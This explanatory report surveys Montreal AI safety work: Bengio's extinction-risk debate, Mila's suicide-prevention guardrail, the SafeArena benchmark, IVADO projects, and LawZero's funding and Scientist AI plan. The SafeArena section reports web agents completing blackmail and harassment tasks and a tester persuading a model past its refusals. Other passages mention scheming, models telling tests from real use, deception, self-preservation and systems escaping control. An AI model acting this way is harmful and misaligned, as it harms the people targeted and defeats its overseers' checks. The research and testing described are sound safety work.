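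Richards and colleagues accept that AI could kill millions of people, for example through a faulty system in a nuclear arsenal. They consider extinction by a superintelligent machine possible but extremely unlikely. They support some research on the extinction risk but oppose making it a global priority, and they cite the Montreal Declaration as an example of work on present harms. Bengio also cites the Declaration, to show that he took those harms seriously long before 2023.

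**Could AI do without people?** The critics argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these. AI needs people to supply its electricity, chips and data centres, much as people need plants to produce oxygen. A superintelligent system would presumably understand this and preserve humanity. It could only do without people once machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and people could see each stage of that automation happening and have a chance to intervene.

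In his 2024 replies to sceptics, Bengio addressed most of the essay's arguments without naming it. He agreed that robotics lagged behind, and said AI systems would have a clear reason to eliminate people once robots could do all physical work. But he expected AI to speed up robotics research, so AI systems might not depend on people for long. In the FAQ he had already argued that a system without a body could pay or manipulate people to act for it.

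The two sides therefore agree that AI's dependence on people offers some protection. The critics are right that building an automated economy would be hard to hide, but governments and companies might see the warning and continue anyway because automation was profitable. An AI that depended on people could also still control them, as humans control the crops they depend on.

The critics compare warnings about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however small the chance that it exists. In both cases, they say, an infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. Societies do not normally decide this way. For example, they spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids.

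Bengio replied that the probability was not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He added that his argument also works if the losses are large but finite. Richards had said in September 2023 that such polls were like asking palaeontologists the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur, because the average would look precise but nobody would know the answer. That is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but it applies equally to the critics' claim that extinction is extremely unlikely, which also has no model behind it.

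Critics expect talk of extinction to draw attention away from surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs, because governments pass a limited number of laws. Measures against extinction can also conflict with efforts to solve other problems. Restricting the public release of AI models, for example, might make a rogue system less likely but would reduce transparency and protect large companies from competition.

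Bengio thinks that the same audits, tests and oversight would help with both kinds of harm. He wrote in 2023 that alarm about extinction had done more to start political discussion of AI regulation than any earlier effort. In 2024 he accepted that open release probably did more good than harm for the time being, but he wanted governments, not company executives, to decide when that changed. Neither side has measured the effect on public attention. In Canada, at least, the extra attention did not produce a law, since the federal AI bill lapsed in 2025.

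Bengio's views have changed more than the other side's. In March 2023 he was warning mainly about misuse, and his later work is about systems that escape control. Richards said in September 2023 that the evidence on AI resembled climate science in the 1970s, and that he would make the problem a priority if the evidence became as clear as climate science was around 2000. He would even have supported a statement that researchers needed to consider extinction. There is no clear public sign that he, Lajoie or Sridhar thinks the newer experiments meet his condition.

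### The *Science* paper and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio has also tried to build agreement among experts. In October 2023 he, Hinton and 22 others released *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, and *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Besides Hinton, the Toronto co-authors included Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and the computer scientists Tegan Maharaj and Sheila McIlraith.

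The *Science* paper called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. It also called for developers of the most powerful systems to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, instead of leaving regulators to prove a danger. The paper contains no new experiments, and the one-third figure is a statement of priorities. Its main value is in showing that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists from several countries, including China, could agree on specific demands.

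The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The team also publishes shorter updates between editions. Bengio (2025) announced one in November 2025 on how developers and governments manage technical risks.

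Independent researchers draft the report from published studies. Outside reviewers and a panel with members from about 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations then comment on the draft, but Bengio and the writers have the final say. People often compare it with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary line by line. Bengio's team can work faster because it doesn't need that approval, but governments have committed themselves to less as a result.

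Mila researchers other than Bengio have also contributed. Sören Mindermann, a postdoctoral researcher there, was scientific lead of the early versions. Shalaleh Rismani, who worked on the Mila and McGill review of responsible AI measures, helped write the 2026 edition.

The 2026 edition concludes that AI systems have improved quickly in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, though they still fail at some simple tasks. It reports that some models can distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less informative. Several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make biological weapons. The report finds that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagree about how likely it is.

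This is more cautious than Bengio's own position, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. When he discussed it with Transformer, he said that AI was still advancing much faster than methods for managing its risks and that policymakers now had to act.

### Why his optimism has risen

In January 2026, Bengio nevertheless said he had become much more optimistic over the previous year. His work at LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025, had persuaded him that developers could build highly capable AI without hidden goals.

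In one of his first essays on catastrophic risk, the FAQ of June 2023, Bengio was already "quite confident" that a superhuman system could be safe if it only answered questions and had no goals of its own. But he also noted that someone could easily write a program that used the system's answers to pursue a goal, as Auto-GPT did with OpenAI's models.

Bengio's new optimism applies to only part of the problem. In 2024 he distinguished between controlling AI and getting companies and countries to coordinate, and a safe design does not make competitors adopt it. He also remains unwilling to rely on his own solution. In May 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he said that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him and that researchers should try several approaches at once.

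## What safety research does Mila do now?

Mila's safety research is mostly about AI systems already in use, such as chatbots that respond badly to people in distress and web agents that carry out harmful requests. Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger work mainly on catastrophic risk, but the institute as a whole did not take up the subject when Bengio did. Mila's professors choose their own research topics, and its staff picked a much narrower problem than catastrophic risk for the institute's safety project.

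### The change of scientific director

After Bengio announced in March 2025 that he would step down as scientific director, Laurent Charlin filled the post from April until Hugo Larochelle took over on 2 September. Before joining Google, Larochelle worked under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and co-founded Whetlab, a start-up that Twitter bought in 2015.

Mila (2025) says Larochelle chairs its Scientific Council and oversees the direction of its research. He also decides which researchers can join. A scientific director can therefore change what Mila works on, but mostly by admitting new people, which takes years.

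Larochelle thinks academic researchers should do work that companies won't, such as finding ways to train AI with much less energy and developing systems that can keep learning (Hemmadi, 2025, *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*). He also encourages AI researchers to work with specialists in other fields, which he calls "AI and x". In one such project, he and an ecologist use drone footage to count and identify the trees in a forest, which could help check whether forests planted to absorb carbon are growing.

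The same reasoning could justify safety research, because companies have less reason to study harms they don't pay for, but none of Larochelle's examples was about safety. He did say he wanted to promote the responsible adoption of AI, which fits Mila's *Strategic Priorities*. The document lists responsible AI but not catastrophic risk, and says responsible AI includes technical work to make algorithms "safer, fairer and more trustworthy".

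In *Est-ce une réelle menace pour l'humanité?*, an interview with the Montreal radio station 98.5 FM, Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, said that people should take seriously scenarios of major failures in financial systems or critical infrastructure. She called for regulation and criticised American efforts to build systems more capable than humans. Bengio goes further and wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

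Mila also raised nearly C$2 million in donations over a year for Bengio's leadership in AI safety and policy, according to its *2024-25 Impact Report*. That is equivalent to about 3.5% of Mila's total revenue of about C$57 million.

### The AI Safety Studio

In the summer of 2025, Mila set up three studios, for safety, society and climate, to turn academic research into practical tools. Simona Gandrabur, who leads the AI Safety Studio, told BetaKit that when she joined, she proposed a change of direction toward work on chatbots that damage their users' mental health (*Mila researchers target "AI psychosis" amid concerns about chatbots' mental health impact*).

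By then, several families had blamed chatbots for a relative's death. The parents of Adam Raine, an American teenager, sued OpenAI after his suicide, alleging that long conversations with its chatbot had deepened his distress. Clinicians had also described "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user's delusions until the person loses touch with reality. Gandrabur blames this partly on training that rewards models for keeping users engaged.

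Mila (2025) announced the studio on 10 October, World Mental Health Day. It paid for the first project with funds from what the announcement calls the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", apparently CAISI. The studio has three priorities:

- guardrails, which are separate programs that check a chatbot's messages and block those they judge harmful
- tests of how AI systems behave over long conversations and when they act as agents
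- research on aligning language models with human values.

Long conversations need their own tests because a user may talk to a chatbot for months before anything goes wrong, without any single message looking dangerous. Gandrabur said the biggest obstacle was the lack of real data on how conversations drift towards psychosis. Such conversations are very private, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of them.

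The studio began by working on guardrails. According to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*, the protections that developers build into a model tend to weaken over long use. A separate program that judges each message on its own avoids this problem because the earlier conversation cannot influence it.

### How the suicide prevention guardrail works

On 9 July 2026, Mila (2026) released a test version of its Suicide Prevention Guardrail with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that builds free safety software. The guardrail is a small text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It is a modified version of BERT, a type of language model that reads text instead of writing it. A chatbot developer can use it as follows:

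1. The chatbot drafts a reply to the user.
2. The guardrail reads the draft and estimates how likely it is to encourage suicide or self-harm, or to help someone attempt it.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold that the developer has set, the guardrail flags the reply.
4. The developer's software blocks the reply, rewrites it or directs the user to help.

The guardrail is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and its open licence lets anyone use or modify it for free. It could therefore help small companies that can't afford a safety team.

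The developers trained the guardrail on synthetic examples, which an AI model wrote from written instructions, so they did not have to use the private conversations of people in crisis. But synthetic replies may differ from those that chatbots produce in actual use, and ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* lists performance on real replies among the work still to do.

Two measures describe how well a classifier like this works. Recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

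F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The guardrail had an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples kept out of training. Its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller set of human-written indirect and coded cases, so it missed roughly 11 in 100. The lower figure is probably the better guide to real use, because the synthetic test examples closely resembled the training data.

The guardrail also reads each reply without the rest of the conversation. "Yes, that would work" looks harmless on its own, but it isn't if the user has just described a plan to hurt themselves. During development, clinicians and suicide helplines raised concerns about context, and Mila plans later versions that read users' messages and longer conversations. Mila says the tool does not replace crisis support or human review.

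### Why false alarms matter

Neither Mila's nor ROOST's announcement gives the guardrail's false alarm rate, the share of safe replies it wrongly flags. Readers can only guess the rate from the F1 score. If half of the 1,200 test examples were harmful, and precision and recall were both 99%, the guardrail would have caught 594 of the 600 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 6 of the 600 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 1%.

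A rate of 1% sounds low, but harmful replies are much rarer in real use than in a test like this. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, 100 of them harmful, and the guardrail catches 89 of those. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
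| 1% | 89 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 89 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 89 | about 100 | 47% |

In general, if a share *p* of replies is harmful, the guardrail's recall is *r* and its false alarm rate is *f*, then the share of flags that are correct is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces more false alarms than correct ones. A false alarm may also block a reply the user needs, such as a message that gently asks whether they are safe. If this happens often, users may stop discussing their feelings, and developers may switch the guardrail off.

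Other developers of mental health filters have tried to reduce false alarms. *MindGuard* (2026), from the company Sword Health, describes classifiers that separate signs of imminent danger from ordinary talk about depression, past trauma or "drowning in work". In tests, the classifiers raised far fewer false alarms than general-purpose filters when set to catch most dangerous messages.

ROOST says that Mila's guardrail has consistently higher recall on suicide-related content than general-purpose filters. The comparison means little without the false alarm rates, because a filter that flagged every reply would have perfect recall.

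ROOST also recommends using several filters together. If two filters each caught 89% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, and their errors were independent, together they would miss about 1.2% of harmful replies and wrongly flag about 2% of safe ones. In practice, similar filters often miss the same cases, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

The studio planned to review the project after a year, using the number of cases correctly detected and the false positive rate. Those are the right measures, and results from real conversations would be much more informative.

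### Harmful requests to web agents

Siva Reddy, a professor at McGill and Mila, works on AI systems that act for their users. One kind is the web agent, a language model connected to a browser so that it can click, type and fill in forms. A web agent that agrees to a harmful request could not only write the text, as a chatbot would, but also post it on a forum or send it to the victim.

Reddy's group tested whether web agents refuse such requests. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) has 250 safe tasks and 250 harmful ones, split evenly across five categories of harm: misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. The agents worked on copies of four kinds of website, including a discussion forum and an online shop, so no real person was at risk. People wrote 150 of the harmful tasks, and a language model helped write the other 100, which the researchers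 then checked.

Each harmful task has a safe counterpart that needs similar skills. In one pair, the agent has to use a shop's contact form either to blackmail the owner or to thank them for a discount. Without the safe task, an agent that failed to send the threat because it could not use the form might look safe.

The researchers tested five models, all from 2024. Their published rates give these results:

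| Model | Safe tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 8% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 18% | 14% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 24% | 26% | 1% |

Claude was the only model that refused most of the harmful tasks. Llama also completed few of them, but it completed even fewer of the safe ones, so incompetence explains its result better than caution does. But the researchers tried to overcome Claude's refusal on 49 tasks, and a human tester eventually persuaded it to carry out all of them.

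The paper's best-known result, given in its abstract, is that GPT-4o completed 34.7% of harmful requests, which is higher than the 23% in the table. The 34.7% figure appears to come from another AI model, which judged whether the agents had succeeded by reading records of what they did. The 23% figure comes from automatic checks of the websites and the agents' answers.

The AI judge also probably rated only the 150 tasks that people had written, not the 250 stated in the paper, because 34.7% matches 52 tasks out of 150 but no whole number out of 250. The automatic checks found that GPT-4o had completed 31 of those 150 tasks.

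People checked the results of only two models. They found that Qwen had completed 22% of the human-written tasks, compared with 24% according to the automatic checks and 27% according to the AI judge. This suggests that the AI judge overcounted somewhat, so 23% is the safer figure for GPT-4o. But the automatic checks can miss a harmful message if the agent posts it in the wrong place.

The team also calculated a "normalized safety score", the share of an agent's completed safe tasks for which it did not complete the harmful counterpart. Claude scored highest, at 55%. But it completed 53 safe tasks and only 19 harmful ones, so by this definition its score should be at least 64%. The published scores are therefore best treated as approximate.

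Tur and colleagues conclude that safety training for conversation transfers poorly to web tasks. The low refusal rates support this. A more direct test would give each model the same requests in an ordinary chat and compare its answers. The tasks also vary in seriousness. One asks for the price range of psychedelic drugs in a shop, which is much less harmful than blackmail, so an overall completion rate can make an agent seem more dangerous than it is.

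However, the purpose of every harmful task is explicit, so real misuse could be harder to detect. A request to delete all of one user's forum posts might be reasonable moderation or an attempt to silence someone, and the agent would have to read the posts to find out.

*Agentic Web* (2025), a survey of research on web agents, describes SafeArena as one of only a few early attempts to test their safety. SafeArena's scores are a poor guide to current models, but its paired tasks remain useful because researchers can run them on newer agents. Reddy is also working on the vulnerabilities of web agents with Gauthier Gidel, Aaron Courville and Chris Pal, in a group organised by IVADO, a Montreal-based AI research consortium.

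### The IVADO group

The group brings together professors from several Quebec universities to study the safety of language models and agents. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* divides its research into three axes:

- **Biases and unsafe behaviour.** Researchers look for prejudices that language models pick up from their training data, and for ways that attackers could exploit web agents. They also study agents that act in the physical world and meet situations they have not seen before.
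- **Interpretability.** This is research on understanding why a model produces a particular answer. Some projects try to explain existing models, and others aim to build models that are easier to understand from the start.
- **Systems with several agents.** Researchers study how agents behave towards one another and how to encourage cooperation. Two pricing agents, for example, might each behave acceptably alone but learn to keep prices high when they compete.

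Sarath Chandar, Foutse Khomh and Pal study whether language models' explanations of their own answers are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the answers. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. If changing only the postal code reverses the decision, the explanation was at best incomplete. Faithful explanations would help people detect discrimination today, and could also help them detect a more advanced system that hid its intentions.

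Bengio works with Christian Gagné and Dhanya Sridhar on models that represent knowledge with symbols, which people can inspect more easily than the numerical settings of a neural network. Bengio and Sridhar both want AI systems that people can understand, though they disagree about extinction. Sridhar co-wrote the 2023 essay that called extinction by a superintelligent machine extremely unlikely.

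IVADO's description of the group mentions catastrophic harm and the possibility that future agents will deceive people, but only one of the group's 12 listed projects is clearly about loss of control. David Krueger is trying to replicate research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues its real aims while hiding them from its developers. Replication is useful because results on scheming can depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

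### David Krueger's research and advocacy

Apart from Bengio, Krueger is the Mila professor whose work deals most directly with human extinction. He interned in AI safety at Google DeepMind in 2018, and in 2023 he joined the founding team of the British government's AI safety institute as a research director. He initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction that Bengio and Hinton signed that year.

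David Scott Krueger became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025. Mila's profile of him describes his aim as reducing the risk of extinction through technical research, education, governance and advocacy. He co-wrote a 2025 paper with David Duvenaud of Toronto and others on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in society.

In 2025 Krueger also founded Evitable, a non-profit separate from Mila that campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. It wants an indefinite pause in AI development, and says countries could enforce one without mass surveillance by agreeing to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

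Evitable's proposal makes a pause easier to verify, because factories are easier to find than copies of a program. It does not make countries more willing to agree to a pause, since governments have strong economic and military reasons to keep their factories, and each would need confidence that its rivals were closing theirs too.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Krueger replied in Anadolu Agency's *Yapay zeka uzmanından "yavaşlamanın" yetmeyeceği* (2026) that this was not enough. He called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on more powerful AI and said people might have only a few years left to prevent systems they could not control.

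Krueger is on leave from the university for 2026 and is not taking new students, so for now students in Montreal have one fewer potential supervisor for work on extinction risk. But his advocacy may reach many more people than a research paper would.

### How many of Mila's professors work on safety?

Mila's impact report does not give the number of its 197 professors who work on safety. The count below is a rough estimate based on IVADO's list of projects. It sorts the 16 professors named in the list by the subjects of their projects, and adds two Mila professors who work on responsible AI, AJung Moon and Catherine Régis. Some people appear in more than one row.

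| Kind of research | Professors counted | Share of 197 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment, including interpretability | 14 | 7% |
| Machine learning security and misuse | 4 | 2% |
| Responsible AI | 4 | 2% |
| Catastrophic risk as a main subject | 2 | 1% |
| At least one of these | 18 | 9% |

The figure for responsible AI is almost certainly too low. Mila says responsible AI has been central to its mission from the start, but the count comes from a list of projects on language models and agents, which leaves out most people who study law, privacy or the social effects of AI. It also leaves out professors who work on alignment or security outside the IVADO group.

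The alignment figure could be too high because it includes any project that tries to explain a model or make it more reliable, even if the researchers would not call their work alignment. Some of the professors on IVADO's list may not belong to Mila. The list is also undated, while Mila's total is from October 2025.

Counting names also doesn't measure how much time people spend on a subject. A professor with one student on a safety project counts as much as someone who works on little else. This matters most for catastrophic risk, where the only two names are Krueger, who is on leave, and Bengio, who is also co-president and scientific director of LawZero.

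## Why was LawZero founded outside Mila, and who pays for it?

LawZero is a non-profit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio launched on 3 June 2025. Its main project is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts the world and has no goals of its own. Building it requires engineers, dedicated computers and a multi-year plan. Mila, where professors choose their own research, is not organised to provide these for one project. Private donors gave LawZero about US$30 million to start. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which would make them by far its largest funders.

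### From a Mila project to a separate organisation

LawZero began inside Mila, which incubated it. Incubators usually give new organisations office space, administrative help and contacts until they can run themselves. LawZero is named after the "zeroth law" in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbids robots from harming humanity.

LawZero says it was founded in response to evidence of deception and self-preservation in the most advanced AI models. It chose to be a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). This explains why Bengio did not start a company. Investors expect a return, and a company earns nothing from a product while holding it back for more safety tests.

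It does not explain why LawZero left Mila, which is also a non-profit. The likely reasons are practical.

Doctoral students do much of the research in a university laboratory. Each needs their own thesis and publications, and most leave after about five years. A large AI system also requires a lot of work that rarely leads to a paper, such as cleaning data, restarting a training run after a machine fails, or rewriting experimental code so that other people can use it. Companies hire engineers for this work, but a professor can hire only a few, usually with fixed-term grants. A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is worth about C$114,000 a year on average, which may not cover the full cost of one experienced machine learning engineer.

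Computing power is a similar problem. University researchers in Canada mostly use clusters such as TamIA, which many groups share. That works well for small experiments, but a project that needed most of a cluster for two months would hold up everyone else. An organisation with its own computers can decide how long its experiments run.

Mila could in principle hire the engineers and buy the computers for Bengio's plan, but it serves professors in fields from health to robotics. LawZero's starting funding was about C$40 million, or roughly 70% of Mila's yearly revenue. Mila would have found it hard to justify spending that much on one professor's plan, especially when three of its other professors had publicly called the danger it addresses extremely unlikely. A separate organisation let donors support the plan without making Mila take a side.

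Concentrating on one plan is also risky. If the idea behind Scientist AI is wrong, LawZero will have to change direction or will have spent its money with little result. A university institute spreads that risk over many research groups, some of which will probably be pursuing contradictory ideas.

### Leadership and remaining ties to Mila

Bengio is LawZero's scientific director. He and Sam Ramadori, the executive director, are co-presidents. Ramadori previously ran BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that uses AI to reduce the energy buildings use for heating and cooling. Because Ramadori handles much of the other work, Bengio can concentrate on research.

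In its announcement of the government money, LawZero (2026) says that an independent board of directors and a Global Advisory Council govern it. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. The other people it names are:

- Jacinda Ardern, former prime minister of New Zealand
- Stefan Löfven, former prime minister of Sweden
- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian and author
- John Rose, former chief executive of the engine maker Rolls-Royce
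- Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila.

It is unclear from the announcement which of these five are directors and which are advisers. Directors of a non-profit are normally responsible for its budget and can replace its executives, while advisers can only make recommendations. None of the six people named, including Eitel, is known mainly as an AI researcher. They could help LawZero deal with governments, but would probably depend on its staff or outside experts to tell them whether the research was going well.

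Pisano's role is the clearest formal link between LawZero and Mila. It could help the two organisations share people and avoid duplicating work, but it also divides her loyalties if they compete for the same researchers or federal money. The informal links include the many LawZero researchers with connections to Mila, and Bengio, who is still a professor at the Université de Montréal.

LawZero and Mila are close enough for people to confuse them. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an excerpt from a book of ideas for Canada's future, says at the top that Mila is building the new system, and only later that LawZero is building it.

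LawZero started with more than a dozen researchers. By February 2026 it was planning to expand to over 200 staff, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026). The September announcement includes a promise of a larger international research team but no current staff number, so it is unclear how much of that growth has happened.

### The money, in order

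The first donors included the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, and Schmidt Sciences, a charity set up by former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Two others were Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, and Coefficient Giving, a large American funder then called Open Philanthropy. Most reports put the total at about US$30 million. Be Giant gives it as $40 million, almost certainly the same sum in Canadian dollars.

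The Gates Foundation then made what Hemmadi calls a major grant. LawZero also lists the chip company Nvidia among its donors, but did not say in its announcement how much either donor gave.

LawZero was never completely separate from the market, since some of these donors have interests in the industry it wants to change. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies building advanced AI. The halt in development that Bengio wants would probably reduce Nvidia's sales, so the donations do not look like an attempt to buy agreement, at least so far.

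On 19 February 2026, at an event alongside an international AI summit in New Delhi, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. A letter of intent records that two sides expect to reach an agreement, but it usually does not oblige either to pay. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, could not yet say how much money LawZero wanted from Ottawa or in total.

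Solomon and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, announced the amount seven months later, on 16 September, at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. Ottawa had released its new national AI strategy three months earlier.

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Private donors | About US$30 million | Raised by the launch |
| By February 2026 | Gates Foundation | Not stated by LawZero | Grant awarded |
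| February 2026 | Canada | None stated | Letter of intent |
| September 2026 | Canada | C$150 million | Announced |
| September 2026 | Germany | €100 million | Announced |

The last two rows do not quite match LawZero's total. Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an AFP report, says that Germany is paying €100 million, half of the C$300 million total. But €100 million was worth more than C$160 million at the time, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Adding Canada's C$150 million gives just over C$310 million. The simplest explanation is that someone rounded the figures, since an exact half would be about €94 million.

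The words "up to" matter more than this difference, because they make C$300 million the maximum and LawZero could receive less. LawZero's announcement gives no payment dates or conditions for receiving the full amount. Governments often release research money in stages, after checking a report or confirming that the recipient has spent the previous payment as agreed. Until there is evidence of such payments, the C$300 million can be counted only as announced funding.

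Germany's digital ministry says its money will support research and development at LawZero's new German site, so LawZero probably cannot spend all of the C$300 million wherever it likes.

### Why Germany is involved

Solomon said that no country could take on such a project alone. Wildberger presented Scientist AI as an alternative to autonomous AI agents that might become uncontrollable, and said the project would strengthen technological sovereignty. Both ministers want advanced AI that doesn't depend on a few American companies. Canada and the European Union were also seeking closer ties because of American trade and foreign policy. On the day of the announcement, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed making Canada an "associate" member of the EU.

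LawZero will open an office in Berlin, where it can hire European researchers who don't want to move to Montreal. If a researcher cost €150,000 a year, including overheads, the €100 million of German money would pay for about 130 researchers for five years. LawZero planned a total staff of just over 200, so either Berlin will employ a large share of them or much of the money will go to something other than salaries, such as computing.

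Two sites would also make it harder to follow a single research plan, one of the advantages of leaving the university. Berlin is normally six hours ahead of Montreal, so the teams would share only two or three hours of a working day.

### Computing with Hypertec and 5C

LawZero also plans to set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. It calls the infrastructure "dedicated", which should mean LawZero does not have to share it, and "sovereign", which usually means the computers and data are in the country and subject to its laws.

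Canadian operators can protect LawZero from a foreign cloud company raising prices or closing LawZero's account, but they can't easily replace the most advanced chips, which are mostly designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. An American export restriction or a chip shortage could still delay LawZero's work.

LawZero's announcement does not give the system's size, cost or opening date, or specify whether LawZero will own or rent the computers. Renting would let it start sooner and replace old chips more easily, while owning could be cheaper if it keeps the machines busy for several years.

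### How far would C$300 million go?

C$300 million is more than five times Mila's yearly revenue and more than 12 times the cost of CIFAR's 2026 round of research chairs.

C$300 million is small compared with the budgets of the companies whose systems LawZero wants to make safer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about US$7 billion on computing in 2024, with about US$5 billion going to research and training and the rest to running its products. At 2024 exchange rates, C$300 million would have paid for roughly 16 days of OpenAI's computing for research and training. Spending by the largest companies has grown quickly since then, so the gap is probably wider now.

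If LawZero employed 200 people at an average of C$200,000 a year, a modest figure for AI researchers, its staff would cost C$40 million a year. If half of the C$300 million went to computing, the other half would cover staff costs for less than four years.

The comparison does not show that LawZero will fail. LawZero does not have to run a chatbot for hundreds of millions of users, and it may be able to test its ideas on models much smaller than the largest commercial ones. But a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, and LawZero could need help from a company or a government to find out. How much computing it needs also depends on the design of Scientist AI, especially on how capable a guardrail has to be compared with the system it checks.

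### Does it depend too much on governments?

LawZero wanted protection from government pressure, but two governments may now provide most of its money. If they pay the full C$300 million, they will account for nearly 90% of the combined funding from the two governments and the launch donors. Including the Gates and Nvidia grants would lower that share somewhat, but the governments would still provide most of the money unless those grants were very large.

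A government could influence LawZero without giving orders, by delaying a payment or making clear that it preferred a useful product to a slow theoretical project. Researchers might also avoid criticising a minister whose department was about to decide on their next grant. Solomon and Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, both praised LawZero for safety, but Solomon also spoke of sovereign capacity and Joly of jobs and competitive industries. Those aims could conflict with LawZero's mission if, for instance, its research showed that a Canadian company should not release a profitable product.

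To guard against outside pressure, LawZero is set up as a non-profit with an independent board and no shareholders. This protects it well against commercial pressure but less well against pressure from governments, because the board still has to find money for salaries. An agreement that fixed payments several years ahead and guaranteed LawZero's right to publish results its funders disliked would offer stronger protection, but the announcement mentions neither term.

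With two governments funding it, LawZero would not lose all its government money if one withdrew. But Germany's money is for the German site, so it could not simply replace Canadian money in Montreal.

Public money does not necessarily silence researchers, since universities and Mila also depend on it and their professors often criticise governments. But professors usually have tenure, which protects them from dismissal for their opinions, and LawZero does not give its employees that protection. Bengio is safer than most of them because he also has a university post and an international reputation.

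For now, Ottawa's position on international oversight is fairly close to Yoshua Bengio's. Two days before the announcement, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global institution, independent of AI companies, to oversee the industry. If LawZero's researchers publicly opposed a Canadian or German policy, that would be a real test of its independence.

Some people may not want LawZero to be completely independent. Be Giant praises its project because it would make AI "answerable to public institutions". Accountability is reasonable to expect from an organisation with so much public money, and governments should be able to check how LawZero spends it. The difficulty is allowing those checks without letting ministers choose the research results.

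### Could it take people away from Mila?

LawZero could draw researchers and engineers from Mila, and its research team's ties to the institute suggest that it already has to some extent. It aims to employ more than 200 people, about as many as Mila has professors. The most serious loss would be experienced researchers who supervise students, because each trains many others over a career.

Recent graduates are a different case, because many of Mila's students will leave for industry whatever LawZero does. If LawZero hires someone who would otherwise have joined a company in California, Montreal gains a safety researcher and Mila loses nobody. LawZero's plan to recruit internationally and open in Berlin should also reduce the effect on Mila. To judge the overall effect, one would need to know where LawZero's employees worked before and what they would have done otherwise.

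LawZero will have to expand quickly in any case. In November 2026, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The article is very favourable to LawZero and gives no details of what the products will be able to do, except that Scientist AI will first be used to check the actions of other AI systems. The short deadline could lead LawZero to assign its new staff to guardrails for existing models before the slower research needed for more powerful ones.

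## How is Scientist AI meant to work, and could it?

Scientist AI is meant to compare many possible explanations of the world with the evidence, then estimate how likely a statement is to be true or an action to cause harm. It is non-agentic, so it answers questions but does not plan or act to bring about outcomes. The basic mathematics is old and reliable, but no one yet knows whether engineers can build such a system at the necessary scale or whether it would stay free of goals. LawZero has published a long theoretical argument but very few experiments, and in November 2026 Be Giant still described the system as under construction.

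### Theories and predictions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a system with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. A theory here describes what causes what, and can be as general as a law of physics or as specific as the reason a particular server keeps crashing.

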